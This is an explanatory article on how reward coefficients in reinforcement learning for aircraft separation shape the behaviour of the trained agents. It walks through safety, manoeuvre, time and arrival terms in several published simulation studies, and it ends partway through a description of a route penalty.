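# Reward coefficients in reinforcement learning for aircraft separation, and how sensitive learned behaviour is to them

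## Aircraft separation as a reinforcement learning problem

In air traffic control, separation means keeping aircraft at least a set minimum distance apart. Human controllers do most of this work for airline flights by giving pilots instructions over the radio. In recent years, research groups have trained software to do it in simulation using reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually learns to favour actions that lead to a higher total reward. Designers usually calculate the reward by adding several terms, such as a penalty for aircraft that come too close and a smaller one for delay, each multiplied by a coefficient, or weight. The designers choose these coefficients themselves, since no aviation rule sets them, and different choices can lead the program to behave differently in the same traffic.

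### Who keeps aircraft apart

The minimum distance between aircraft depends on the place and the equipment. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Radar Separation* requires controllers using a single radar near an airport to keep aircraft at least 3 nautical miles apart within 40 miles of the antenna and at least 5 miles apart farther out. Between airports, the usual minimum is 5 miles, and it doubles at about 60,000 feet and above. Controllers may accept 2.5 miles on final approach under some conditions, while a small aircraft behind one of the largest jets may need 8 miles because of wake turbulence. Aircraft at safely different altitudes can be closer horizontally than these minimums.

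A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer than the applicable minimum. This breaches the rules but is usually far from an accident, so researchers also count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), which are much closer approaches used as a stand-in for collisions in simulation. A conflict usually means a predicted loss of separation if two aircraft stay on their present courses.

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divides conflict management into three layers in the operational concept it presented to a conference in 2003. In the first, strategic layer, planners arrange airspace, schedules and traffic flows, mostly before take-off, so that fewer conflicts arise. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of eastbound aircraft flying at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. The second layer is tactical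 separation, which ICAO calls separation provision. Someone detects a conflict, chooses a solution, has the aircraft carry it out and monitors whether it works.

Collision avoidance, the third layer, acts when the second has failed, mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which projects both aircraft forward in straight lines. If they will pass too close, it instructs the pilot to climb, descend or limit a climb or descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react. Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about eight when only one of the two aircraft has it. Its successor, ACAS X, chooses its instructions using a policy that its designers compute from a set of penalties. ICAO does not let designers count collision avoidance when they calculate whether a method of separation is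 safe enough, so a tactical system has to meet its safety target without it.

Small drones need the same layers, but on shorter timescales. *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues, 2025) describes, for NASA, a scheme in which tactical separation starts three minutes before a predicted near mid-air collision (NMAC). A second tactical level, "detect and avoid", takes over in the last minute, with an onboard collision avoidance system as backup.

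Most research on learned separation concerns the tactical layer, where the controller works today. Under ICAO's concept, the aircraft's operator is responsible for separation unless safety or the design of the system calls for a separation service. For airliners in busy airspace, a controller on the ground provides this service.

Recent AI tools have not changed this. On 21 September 2026, the FAA began limited use of SMART, a strategic planning platform, around Washington. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART combines about 200 data streams to predict congestion hours or days ahead, and that FAA staff must review its recommendations. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* states that controllers remain responsible for separation.

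Britain's Project Bluebird comes closer to the controller's own job. NATS, the country's main provider of air traffic services, runs it with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's simulated copy of the airspace that the London control centre handles. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of assessing AI agents that involves human experts. According to the project's account in a 2025 publication by CANSO, an association of air traffic service providers, the agents failed their first trial. The team blamed a shortage of processing power and considered the design sound. Aerospace America described a further experiment, planned for 2026, in which an agent would receive real-time data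 about aircraft. Receiving live data is a much smaller step than issuing instructions, and neither account describes an agent separating real traffic. Learned separation policies are still research systems, and the evidence about them comes from simulation.

### One aircraft and a crossing

Brittain and Wei (2019), in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, simulated airspace where three routes meet at two crossings. Thirty Boeing 747s enter at random times over a few minutes. They must stay on their routes, so only their speed can change. Every 12 seconds, each aircraft slows to its minimum cruising speed, holds its current speed, or accelerates to its maximum. The aim is to keep every pair at least 3 nautical miles apart.

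When we consider one of these aircraft as it nears a crossing, we call it the *ownship* and the others around it *intruders*, although they have an equal right to be there.

The *state* is the information available for the decision. It includes the ownship's speed, acceleration, and distances to the crossing and to the end of its route, along with similar figures for the three nearest relevant aircraft. An aircraft on the other route stops being relevant once it has passed the crossing. The state therefore describes only part of the traffic and could omit a fourth approaching aircraft.

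The *action* is the choice to slow down, hold speed or accelerate. A *policy* is the learned rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. In this research the policy is a neural network.

After each action comes a *reward*, a single number, which in this field is more often a penalty. A typical reward for the crossing could look like this:

r = −(w₁ × L) − (w₂ × C) − (w₃ × M) − (w₄ × T)

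L is 1 if the ownship is in a loss of separation during the step, and 0 otherwise. C measures how close the nearest aircraft is, and starts to rise before separation is lost. M is 1 if the ownship has just changed speed. T is 1 at every step until the ownship leaves the area, so a slower flight accumulates a larger penalty. The four w's are the coefficients. Brittain and Wei's reward has only the first two terms. They list minimising delay among the objectives, but their reward does not penalise it directly.

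Training does not aim for the best reward at the next step. It aims for the best *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Brittain and Wei set it at 0.99. Its effect depends on the length of the time step. With 12-second steps, a penalty five minutes (25 steps) away counts at 78% of its full size, and one almost 14 minutes away counts at half. With one-second steps, the same discount factor would halve a penalty little more than a minute away.

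Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reward subtracts 1 for each step of lost separation, 0.05 for a change of speed and 0.01 for each step of flying time, and ignore the closeness penalty. If the ownship holds its speed, it will be too close to an intruder for two steps, five minutes from now. Those two steps add −(0.99²⁵ + 0.99²⁶), or about −1.55, to the return. If it slows down at once, it loses 0.05 immediately. It also stays in the area for, say, four extra steps at the end of a ten-minute flight, which reduce the return by about 0.02 after discounting. The total is about −0.07, so slowing down gives a much higher return.

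In training, the learner has to estimate the returns from thousands of simulated flights because it is not given this sum. The intruders in those flights also change speed, and the conflict may not occur.

### Training in a simulator

Brittain and Wei used BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology. BlueSky models how fast each type of aircraft can fly, how it responds to a command and where it is a few seconds later. It runs faster than real time, which matters when training takes thousands of runs. The researcher adds the traffic scenario, the list of actions and the reward. Many groups have written their own simulators and scenarios instead. In *BlueSky-Gym*, Groot, Leto and colleagues say this makes results hard to compare, so they provide seven standard tasks built on BlueSky.

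Two training algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. It also limits how far one update can move the policy, because a single large update can ruin a policy that was working. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to predict the return that will follow each available action, and the aircraft takes the action with the highest predicted return. Brittain and Wei combined PPO's limit on updates with an older method that also adjusts the policy directly. Yarramreddy and colleagues used a variant of DQN for a drone that picks one of 91 headings, up to 45 degrees either side of its route.

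Brittain and Wei trained one network and gave every aircraft a copy. Each copy receives its own aircraft's state, so one 747 may slow down while another accelerates. The rewards are local. If two of thirty aircraft lose separation, those two are penalised and the other 28 are not. Sharing lets the network learn from every aircraft's experience, and the number of aircraft can vary without any change to the network. It also means that retraining with a new reward coefficient changes the behaviour of all the traffic. With a larger penalty for speed changes, for example, the ownship and every intruder it meets become less likely to slow down.

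Brittain and Wei trained the policy for the crossings on 20,000 simulated runs, which took less than four days, and then tested it on 200 more. On average, 29.99 of the 30 aircraft got through without a loss of separation. The reported mean and spread are consistent with one pair coming too close in a single run. In a simpler layout, where two routes merge into one, all 30 got through every time. These are good results, but they are for one type of aircraft on fixed routes, with one setting of the coefficients.

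### Two jobs for a coefficient

Some coefficients represent the designers' preferences. Training cannot determine whether avoiding a minute of delay is worth a tenth of a percentage point of extra risk. Someone has to decide how bad delay is compared with a loss of separation, and w₄ and w₁ encode that decision, whether or not anyone thought of it in those terms.

Other coefficients are there to help the agent learn. If the only penalty is for lost separation, an untrained agent acting at random receives mostly zeros and occasionally a large negative reward. The mistake that led to that penalty may have happened 20 or 30 steps earlier. A small penalty that grows as the aircraft converge gives feedback much sooner. Researchers call a reward *sparse* if it comes only with rare events and *dense* if it comes at nearly every step. In BlueSky-Gym, all four tasks that involve avoiding other aircraft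 use both.

Writers tend to use "reward shaping" for two different things: making the final strategy match the goal, and speeding up learning. Yarramreddy and colleagues speak of shaping the reward correctly for the first purpose, and they add small rewards at each step for the second. When an encounter ends, their drone receives 0.75, minus 0.5 if the conflict was still unresolved with a minute to go, and minus 0.001 for each unit of energy beyond what the direct route would have used. Along the way, it gains 0.001 for each unit of distance it moves towards its destination and loses 0.002 for each unit of energy it uses.

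Energy therefore enters the return twice, and the term meant to speed up learning also increases the penalty for using energy. If both terms use the same unit, a detour that uses one extra unit lowers the return by about 0.003 before discounting, three times the penalty from the final sum alone. Yarramreddy and colleagues call their results preliminary, and say they had neither fine-tuned these values nor run a sensitivity analysis on them.

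The same thing can happen with any hint that stays in the reward, because training maximises the whole return, including terms the designers meant only as guidance. Potential-based shaping is an exception because it leaves the best policy unchanged. In Brittain and Wei's reward, the penalty for closeness begins at 10 nautical miles, although the minimum separation is 3. An aircraft 6 nautical miles from its neighbour therefore receives a penalty at every step, even though it has broken no rule.

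## The safety terms: penalties for lost separation and for closeness

Brittain and Wei's reward covers both lost separation and closeness with one formula. It depends only on d, the distance in nautical miles from the ownship to the closest other aircraft:

- r = −1 if d is below 3
- r = −α + β × d if d is at least 3 but below 10
- r = 0 if d is 10 or more

Brittain and Wei set α to 0.1 and β to 0.005. The reward is then −0.085 at 3 miles, −0.07 at 6 miles, and about −0.05 just short of 10 miles.

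### What each piece does

The −1 penalty for lost separation reflects the goal, but it is a sparse reward, and it becomes sparser as the policy improves. The 200 test runs at the crossings probably contained a single loss of separation in about 300,000 decisions, assuming a flight takes ten minutes, or 50 steps. The middle piece of the reward lets the learner distinguish a pass at 3.1 miles from one at 9, which it could not do with the −1 alone.

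The middle piece gives less warning than the 10-mile figure suggests. Suppose two aircraft approach a right-angled crossing at 480 knots each, on course to collide. The distance between them shrinks by about 2.3 miles in each 12-second step, so they go from 10 miles apart to 3 in about 37 seconds. These aircraft can only change speed, and one that flies 60 knots slower for 37 seconds drops back by 0.6 miles, so it needed to slow down minutes earlier. The learner still has to connect the penalty with a much earlier decision, as it would with the −1 alone, but it gets many more penalties to learn from.

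The offset α moves the whole line up or down, so it sets the base penalty for being in the 3-to-10-mile zone. The slope β sets how much the reward rises with each extra mile of distance, here 0.005 per step. The cut-off determines how much of the surrounding traffic counts as close. The offset affects an aircraft's best choice only if the aircraft can change how many steps it spends in the zone. Otherwise, only the slope matters.

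With these numbers, one step of lost separation carries about the same penalty as 14 steps, or just under three minutes, spent 6 miles from another aircraft. A 747 that follows another at 6 miles for ten minutes loses about 2.8 from its return after discounting, but it would lose only about 2 for two steps of lost separation at a crossing. A controller would probably consider the lost separation worse. This comparison is an inference from the formula, and the simulated aircraft may never have faced such a choice, but small penalties do add up when an aircraft incurs them at every step.

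With these values, the policy was already good at the crossings after about 7,500 of the 20,000 training runs, and near its best at the merge after 2,000. At the crossings, an average of 29.99 out of 30 flights were conflict-free. Brittain and Wei describe this as resolving 99.97% of conflicts, but the percentage is a share of all aircraft, including any that never had a conflict to resolve. They report results for only one pair of values for α and β, so we cannot tell from the tests how much the closeness penalty contributed.

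### The slope in D2MAV-A

The group's next system, D2MAV-A, uses an attention network so that each aircraft can account for a varying number of others. It also adds a small penalty for speed changes. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020) keeps the form of the closeness term and its offset of 0.1, but prints the slope as 0.05 instead of 0.005, which reverses the term's sign.

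| Distance to nearest aircraft | Brittain and Wei (offset 0.1, slope 0.005) | D2MAV-A as printed (offset 0.1, slope 0.05) | Hypothetical (offset 0.5, slope 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | −0.085 | +0.05 | −0.35 |
| 6 miles | −0.07 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Just under 10 miles | −0.05 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 10 miles or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taken literally, the printed values give aircraft a bonus for flying near one another, and the bonus is largest just inside 10 miles. At that distance, an aircraft would offset the penalty for a full step of lost separation in three steps, or 36 seconds. It would also gain by flying slowly, since each extra step near another aircraft adds to its return.

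The D2MAV-A paper alone does not show whether this is a misprint, but a later paper from the group makes a misprint likely. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, build on D2MAV-A, use the same formula, and explain that the offset and slope are meant to keep the reward between −1 and 0. The printed pair gives a reward outside that range at every distance from 3 to 10 miles. With an offset of 0.1, the slope can be no larger than 0.01. The simplest explanation is that the slope is missing a zero, and adding it would restore the 2019 value. The offset could also be wrong, since the last column shows that 0.5 with a slope of 0.05 would give a sensible penalty that falls to zero at 10 miles.

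The group's later work does not settle which of these it was. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, 2023) keeps the linear closeness term but applies the −1 only to near mid-air collisions (NMACs), so its coefficients apply to different distances. The training code would show which it was, if it is the version used for the published results.

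The results do little to show whether the closeness term acted as a penalty or a bonus. The group tested D2MAV-A on three case studies in BlueSky and reported shorter training, better performance and a more efficient policy. We would expect the penalty to produce a high rate of conflict-free flights, but the bonus could too, because an aircraft earning 0.40 per step just inside 10 miles would still have good reason to avoid the −1. Distinguishing the two would require data on how far apart the aircraft flew and how long they stayed in the sector. Under the bonus, they should stay longer and bunch just inside the 10-mile line.

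### Charging by the step or by the event

The same formula, with the same −1 penalty, can also produce different totals in different simulations. Brittain and Wei's 2019 simulation runs until all 30 aircraft have left, and aircraft incur the penalty at every 12-second step for which they are too close. Guo and colleagues' 2021 simulation ends a flight as soon as it loses separation, so a flight can incur the penalty only once. A loss of separation lasting three steps adds up to a penalty of about 2.97 under the 2019 rules, but only 1 under the 2021 rules.

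A penalty per step gives an aircraft a reason to get clear quickly, but it also makes the total penalty depend on the length of the step. In *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*, Badea, Groot and colleagues subtract 10 for each intrusion, which means two aircraft coming within 5 miles of each other. Although they list this as a penalty per intrusion, they calculate the reward at the end of every 5-second step. Each aircraft would therefore lose about 60 for an intrusion of half a minute. With 12-second steps it would lose 20 or 30. Copying a coefficient to a simulator with a different step length changes the total penalty unless the coefficient is adjusted.

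Long steps can also hide a brief violation. In the right-angled crossing above, a pair that passes at 2.8 miles is inside the 3-mile limit for only about 2.2 miles of relative movement, slightly less than it covers in one step. If the simulator measures distance only at each step, as Brittain and Wei's description suggests, the pair could lose and regain separation between two measurements without any penalty.

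Applying the penalty once per event avoids the dependence on step length, but then a long violation is penalised no more than a short one. Ending the flight when separation is lost also ends the closeness penalties, which can reward an aircraft for losing separation sooner. If Guo and colleagues had used the 2019 coefficients and discount factor, an aircraft that would otherwise have spent 16 more steps, a little over three minutes, at 6 miles from its neighbour would have got a higher return by losing separation immediately. This follows from the arithmetic, and they do not report any such behaviour, but it would be worth checking for in any system that combines penalties at each step with early termination.

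Yarramreddy and colleagues include a fixed 0.75 in their drone's reward at the end of an encounter so that the drone does not learn to avoid ending it. Their penalty for resolving a conflict late is also a single fixed amount, with a sharp threshold. There is no penalty for resolving a conflict 61 seconds before the predicted collision, but the penalty is 0.5 at both 59 seconds and 10 seconds.

Some designers score only the outcome of an encounter. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) describes a simplified simulation in which aircraft must stay at least 1,000 metres apart. The agent receives −100 for violating that distance, −10 for keeping it but failing to return to the original path, and +100 for keeping it and returning.

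The effect of the −100 penalty depends more on its balance with the other scores than on its size. Suppose an aircraft can either stay safe for certain and miss its path, which scores −10, or try a manoeuvre that is equally likely to violate separation or return it safely to the path. Ignoring discounting, the manoeuvre has an expected score of 0, so the aircraft should prefer it, and should keep preferring it until the chance of a violation reaches 55%. If there is nearly always a safe way back to the path, this choice will seldom arise and the scores may work well. Otherwise, the large bonus for returning weakens the penalty.

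### Severity and numbers

In Brittain and Wei's formula, the penalty is −1 whether the nearest aircraft is 2.9 miles away or 100 metres away. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses two penalty levels to train a policy that generates actions with a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and refines it in stages. At each step, the ownship loses 0.5 for every intruder at its own flight level that is between 0.2 and 10 kilometres away, and 1 for every one closer than 0.2 kilometres. The paper's separation minimum is 10 kilometres, about 5.4 nautical miles, and its threshold for an NMAC is 0.2 kilometres.

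Doubling the penalty rate for a near-collision adds only 2% to the total penalty when an intruder passes straight through the ownship's position at a steady relative speed, because the intruder covers 20 kilometres inside the separation minimum and only 0.4 kilometres inside the NMAC distance. At a high closing speed, the intruder could cross those 0.4 kilometres between two steps, and the ownship would never incur the higher rate. This calculation uses the basic formula, but Li and colleagues also tighten the termination rules and safety weights as training moves to denser traffic, which may make the penalty for a near-collision considerably larger than the formula implies.

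Their policy succeeded in 94.1% of the densest scenarios, with about 59% fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the next-best method. The study compared learning methods, so these results are only weak evidence about the two grades of penalty.

Li and colleagues describe their safety penalties as large, but whether they are large depends on the rest of the reward. At every step they also subtract the square of the distance to the target waypoint, with a coefficient of 1. If the simulator measures that distance in kilometres, an aircraft 10 kilometres from its waypoint loses 100 per step, which is 200 times the penalty for a loss of separation. If the simulator instead scales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1, the same term with the same coefficient can never exceed 2.

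Other groups set much larger gaps between penalty levels. In *An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques*, Mollinga and van Hoof (2020) subtract 1 for each step an aircraft spends in a penalty area around another and 100 for a crash, so 100 steps in the area incur the same penalty as one crash.

Reward functions differ in how they penalise closeness to several intruders at once. Brittain and Wei count only the nearest aircraft, so an ownship already within 3 miles of one aircraft receives no further penalty for coming within 3 miles of a second, although the second aircraft receives its own −1. Li and colleagues add up the penalties, so two intruders 8 kilometres away bring the same total penalty per step as one near-collision. *A Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) multiplies the number of aircraft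 in a collision region by one weight and the number within 5 miles by another.

When penalties are summed over neighbouring aircraft, the total grows with traffic. If Brittain and Wei's closeness term applied to every neighbour, ten aircraft at 9 miles would give the ownship a penalty of 0.55 per step, more than half the penalty for a loss of separation, even though no aircraft had lost separation. Coefficients chosen in light traffic would therefore give the safety terms much more weight in a busy sector. Counting only the nearest aircraft avoids this but ignores the rest.

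Badea and colleagues add up rewards in a different sense, by giving every aircraft the total for all aircraft in the simulation. They do this because a third aircraft can contribute to an intrusion without being part of it, and a local penalty would not apply to that aircraft. They acknowledge that sharing rewards creates a credit assignment problem. When an intrusion elsewhere lowers an aircraft's reward, the learning algorithm may wrongly attribute the drop to what that aircraft just did and change a good action. They warn that this can slow or even prevent learning.

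### Where the penalty should start

A closeness penalty that applies at too great a distance should teach aircraft to avoid traffic that poses no danger. Under Brittain and Wei's reward, a 747 following another at 8 miles and the same speed loses 0.06 at every step. Dropping back to 10 miles would end this penalty without incurring another, because the reward doesn't penalise speed changes or late arrival. At 480 knots, widening the gaps on a route from 5 miles to 10 halves its capacity from 96 aircraft an hour to 48. Brittain and Wei reported how many aircraft got through but not how far apart they flew, so it is unknown whether the trained aircraft spread out like this.

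The jump at the cut-off strengthens this incentive. Moving from 3 miles to just under 10 improves the reward by 0.035 per step, while crossing the 10-mile line adds another 0.05. We might therefore expect aircraft to stay just outside the line, where a small error in measured position could switch the penalty on and off, although none of the published results test for this. The jump would disappear if the penalty fell to zero at the cut-off, which requires a slope of 0.01 per mile with an offset of 0.1.

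A penalty can also start too late. Li and colleagues' safety penalty starts only at the separation minimum, as does Badea and colleagues'. The best policy may still act early, since the return includes future penalties, but the learner has to discover how early actions affect those penalties. If the reward also penalises manoeuvres and some conflicts disappear on their own, waiting can produce a higher return than acting early.

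Badea and colleagues instead include advance warning in the policy's input. Each aircraft receives its current distance to its neighbours and the distance expected four steps (20 seconds) later. They report that their policy can maintain safe separation even with position errors, delayed actions and wind. This suggests that a graded closeness penalty is not essential. However, their simulated aircraft change speed and heading instantly, turning by up to 22.5 degrees in one step, so late reactions are far more effective than they would be for a real airliner.

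Mollinga and van Hoof use potential-based shaping to give early feedback without penalising every nearby aircraft. It rewards a change in distance instead of the distance itself. Each situation has a score, called its potential, which is higher when the closest neighbour is farther away. The learner receives the new potential, multiplied by the discount factor, minus the old one. Over a whole flight the intermediate potentials cancel out, leaving only the first and last. An aircraft that follows another at 6 miles for ten minutes therefore does not build up a large penalty, while one that opens the gap is rewarded immediately. Their separate −1 for being in the penalty area still accumulates.

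*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) bases the penalty on the smallest distance between two aircraft when the simulator projects their paths forward. The penalty is small if this distance is well above the 5-mile minimum and rises steeply as it nears the minimum. A second factor increases the penalty as the aircraft get closer to each other, because the problem is more urgent. Two aircraft 6 miles apart on diverging courses would incur little penalty, while two that are still far apart but heading for the same point would incur more as they converged. If one of them turns away, its penalty falls as soon as the projection changes, so the learner gets credit for the right manoeuvre well before the aircraft would have met. But if an intruder is about to turn towards the ownship and the projection does not include that turn, the penalty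 stays low until the turn begins.

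## The efficiency terms: penalties for manoeuvres, delay and detours

Safety terms alone do not reward steady flight or prompt arrival. Under Brittain and Wei's 2019 reward, an aircraft that speeds up and slows down every 12 seconds scores as well as one that holds a constant speed, provided both stay equally far from other traffic. In a real sector, each speed change would require another radio instruction. Later designers therefore added small penalties for manoeuvring, flying time and leaving the route, and some added a bonus for arriving.

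### The manoeuvre penalty

D2MAV-A's reward includes a term that depends only on the action:

- 0 if the aircraft holds its speed
- −ψ if it accelerates or decelerates

*A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* sets ψ at 0.001. According to the paper, an aircraft should change speed only when it might otherwise lose separation, and ψ should be much smaller than the closeness offset of 0.1 so that safety still comes first.

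At this setting, one step of lost separation carries the same penalty as 1,000 speed changes. An aircraft that changed speed at all 50 decisions of a ten-minute flight would lose about 0.04 from its return after discounting, so it should accept all 50 changes to avoid an immediate 4% risk of losing separation for one step. The speed-change penalty therefore mostly affects the choice between actions that are about equally safe.

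In tests on three route layouts, aircraft controlled by D2MAV-A held their speed far more often than those controlled by its predecessor, D2MAV, which had no manoeuvre penalty. D2MAV-A was at least as safe. On one layout, all 30 aircraft got through in every run, compared with an average of 29.57 for D2MAV. But D2MAV-A also had a different neural network and learned from 30 simulated runs at a time instead of five. A better network might avoid needless speed changes even without a penalty, so the comparison does not show how much the penalty contributed.

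The manoeuvre penalty applies to changes in speed, so an aircraft can slow down once, lose 0.001, and hold the lower speed for the rest of the flight without further penalty.

### The time penalty

An airliner has to keep moving, which limits how much delay it can cause by slowing down, but a helicopter or air taxi can stop in mid-air. *AAM-Gym* (Brittain, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022) describes a testbed for such aircraft, developed at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The simulated aircraft follow helicopter routes around New York and choose between slowing towards zero, keeping their current speed and accelerating towards 150 knots. The safety part of the reward has the same three pieces as Brittain and Wei's, but the −1 applies only within 150 metres, the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The closeness term, −α + δ × d, applies from there to 3,000 metres.

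The reward also subtracts ψ for any action other than keeping the current speed, and Ω at every step to discourage holding. The settings are α = 1, δ = 0.0003, ψ = 0.001 and Ω = 0.001.

These values make sense only if d is in metres. The closeness penalty then falls from 0.955 at 150 metres to 0.1 just inside 3,000 metres. If d were in feet, the penalty would become a bonus at about 1 kilometre and reach +1.95 at the cut-off. If d were in nautical miles, the penalty would stay close to 1 throughout, so the learner would get almost no reward for moving away.

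With d in metres, the closeness penalty is much larger than the time penalty. An aircraft 2,000 metres from its neighbour loses 0.4 per step, as much as it would lose in 400 steps of delay. Discounting weakens the time penalty further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.001 at every step can never add up to more than 0.1, even if the aircraft stays in the air forever. An aircraft loses that much in a single step just inside the 3,000-metre line. In theory, an aircraft about to pass another would therefore get a higher return by hovering indefinitely somewhere that stayed clear of traffic, though it could rarely find such a place on a busy route.

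Indirect evidence suggests that some of the trained aircraft did hold. A training run ended only when all 100 aircraft had reached their destinations, so holding made runs longer. Brittain and colleagues compared three learners, which completed different numbers of runs in 100 hours, and concluded that the best learner had found a strategy with less holding. The numbers may also differ because the learners needed different amounts of computing time per run.

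The published tests measured safety. In the 25-minute training scenario, the best learner reduced NMACs to about 1% of the number without separation software. In a new five-hour scenario with 678 aircraft, the figure was 49%. Brittain and colleagues suggest that the learners needed more training or a harder training scenario. They did not publish alert or holding rates, although the testbed can record both, so the published results cannot show whether ψ and Ω had the intended effect.

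### A separate penalty for changing altitude

The 2023 successor, *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, lets aircraft climb and descend between five lanes stacked 300 feet apart. The penalty is 0.001 for a speed change, 0.01 for a climb or descent, and 0.001 for every 4-second step. One climb instruction therefore carries the same penalty as ten speed changes or, before discounting, 40 seconds of delay.

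The manoeuvre and time coefficients for speed are the same as in AAM-Gym, but they matter much more because the closeness penalty is far smaller. Its offset is 0.1 and its slope 0.0001, with a cut-off at 3,280 feet. Although the paper gives the cut-off in feet, the slope again works only in metres, because the penalty reaches zero at 1,000 metres, or 3,280 feet. At its largest, the closeness penalty equals about 85 steps of delay, compared with 955 in AAM-Gym. Changing α and δ while keeping ψ and Ω at 0.001 therefore shifted the balance from safety towards efficiency by a factor of about 11.

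Discounting also makes delay count for less on longer flights. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 4-second steps, a ten-minute flight accumulates a time penalty of about 0.078, and doubling the flight to 20 minutes adds only 0.017. An aircraft at the start of a ten-minute flight has to save about 18 seconds to make a single speed change, with its penalty of 0.001, worthwhile, because the time saved comes at the end of the flight and is heavily discounted.

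Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden tested the policy on 100 three-hour samples of simulated traffic. Most of its actions were to maintain speed or altitude, and the researchers attribute the share of "speed up" actions to the time penalty. When at least 95% of aircraft used the policy, NMACs fell to 5% of the number without it. The aircraft climbed more often than they descended, although the penalties were equal. The researchers attribute this to starting altitudes, which were slightly skewed towards the lower lanes.

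These results are consistent with the purpose of the penalties, but the study used only one set of coefficients. We would need to compare this policy with one trained without the penalties to know how many manoeuvres they prevented. The action counts also do not show how much time the aircraft saved.

### The arrival bonus

Another way to discourage delay is to reward arrival. In their experiments with the diffusion-based method, Li and colleagues give the aircraft +1 for reaching its waypoint and −0.001 for each step of about 30 seconds, but elsewhere in the same paper the step penalty is 0.01. A loss of separation carries a penalty of 0.5. Before discounting, that equals the step penalties for more than four hours of flying at the lower value, but only 25 minutes at the higher one. Crossing the 400-kilometre-wide simulated airspace takes half an hour at 800 km/h, the speed of the other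 aircraft.

The bonus also creates time pressure. With Li and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, arriving one step later reduces the value of the bonus by 1%. For an aircraft about to arrive, that is a loss of 0.01, ten times the explicit time penalty of 0.001. Removing the time penalty would therefore leave most of the incentive to hurry.

This bonus can outweigh the safety penalty, as can the +100 for returning to the original path in the 2023 deconfliction study. An aircraft that loses separation once and then reaches its waypoint scores about +0.5 before discounting and time penalties. One that stays safe but runs out of time scores about −0.5, because the penalty for running out of time is roughly the same as for a loss of separation.

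### Five terms in one reward

Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, combine all these terms except the route penalty, which their drones do not need because they fly fixed routes and can only change speed. Every 3 seconds, each drone receives the sum of five parts:

- **Separation:** −1 within 100 metres of another drone, after which both leave the simulation. From 100 to 500 metres, the penalty shrinks in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.
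- **Speed:** −0.001 when within about 5 metres per second of a standstill, and −0.0001 when close to maximum speed.
- **Manoeuvres:** −0.0001 for any action other than holding speed, and another −0.00001 for choosing a different action from the previous step.
- **Arrival:** +0.1 for coming within 50 metres of the destination.
- **Time:** −0.0001 per step, and −1 for still being in the air after 18 minutes.

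The speed term penalises hovering directly, at ten times the rate of the time penalty. The deadline also matters much more than the penalty per step. The time penalties over an 18-minute flight total only 0.036, while missing the deadline carries the same penalty as an NMAC.

Sharifi and colleagues simulated package deliveries over a suburb of Dallas, where two companies each fly ten drones on routes that merge and cross. Each company trains its own policy. One company's drones are faster and detect traffic at 1,000 metres, while the other's detect it at 750 metres. Averaged over five training seeds, 97.75% of drones completed their missions, with 0.22 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per run. There were 0.77 NMACs per run when both fleets used a rule-based method. When both fleets had identical drones and used learned policies, the drones completed 98.95% of missions.

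The learned policies were safer but slower. Average flight time rose from 5.88 minutes under the rules to 7.23 for the faster fleet, and from 7.13 to 8.94 for the slower fleet. Under this reward, the safety gain far outweighed the delay. Each drone's chance of being in an NMAC fell by about 5.5 percentage points, worth 0.055, while the extra minute and a half in the air added only about 0.003 in time penalties. A company that cared more about delivery times would need a much larger time penalty, and the experiment does not show how safe the resulting policy would be.

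Sharifi and colleagues also conclude that the outcome favours the company with the stronger drones, whose missions are shorter. But the relative gap in mission length was nearly as large when both fleets followed the rules, so most of it may reflect the difference in top speed.

When a learned fleet shared the airspace with a slower rule-based one, it had the fewest NMACs of any combination (0.006 per run) and shorter missions than two learned fleets, but a lower average reward. Sharifi and colleagues attribute the lower reward to the rule-based drones' inefficient speed changes. The manoeuvre penalties look too small to explain the whole difference. They can subtract at most 0.00011 per step, while the average reward was about 0.00035 lower, if the published averages are per step. Penalties for closeness or slow flight probably account for the rest.

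### Staying on the route with few instructions

Aircraft that can turn also need a reason to follow their route. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues use a penalty based on d, the distance in nautical miles from the centre of the route:

route term = exp(−(d/6)²) − 1

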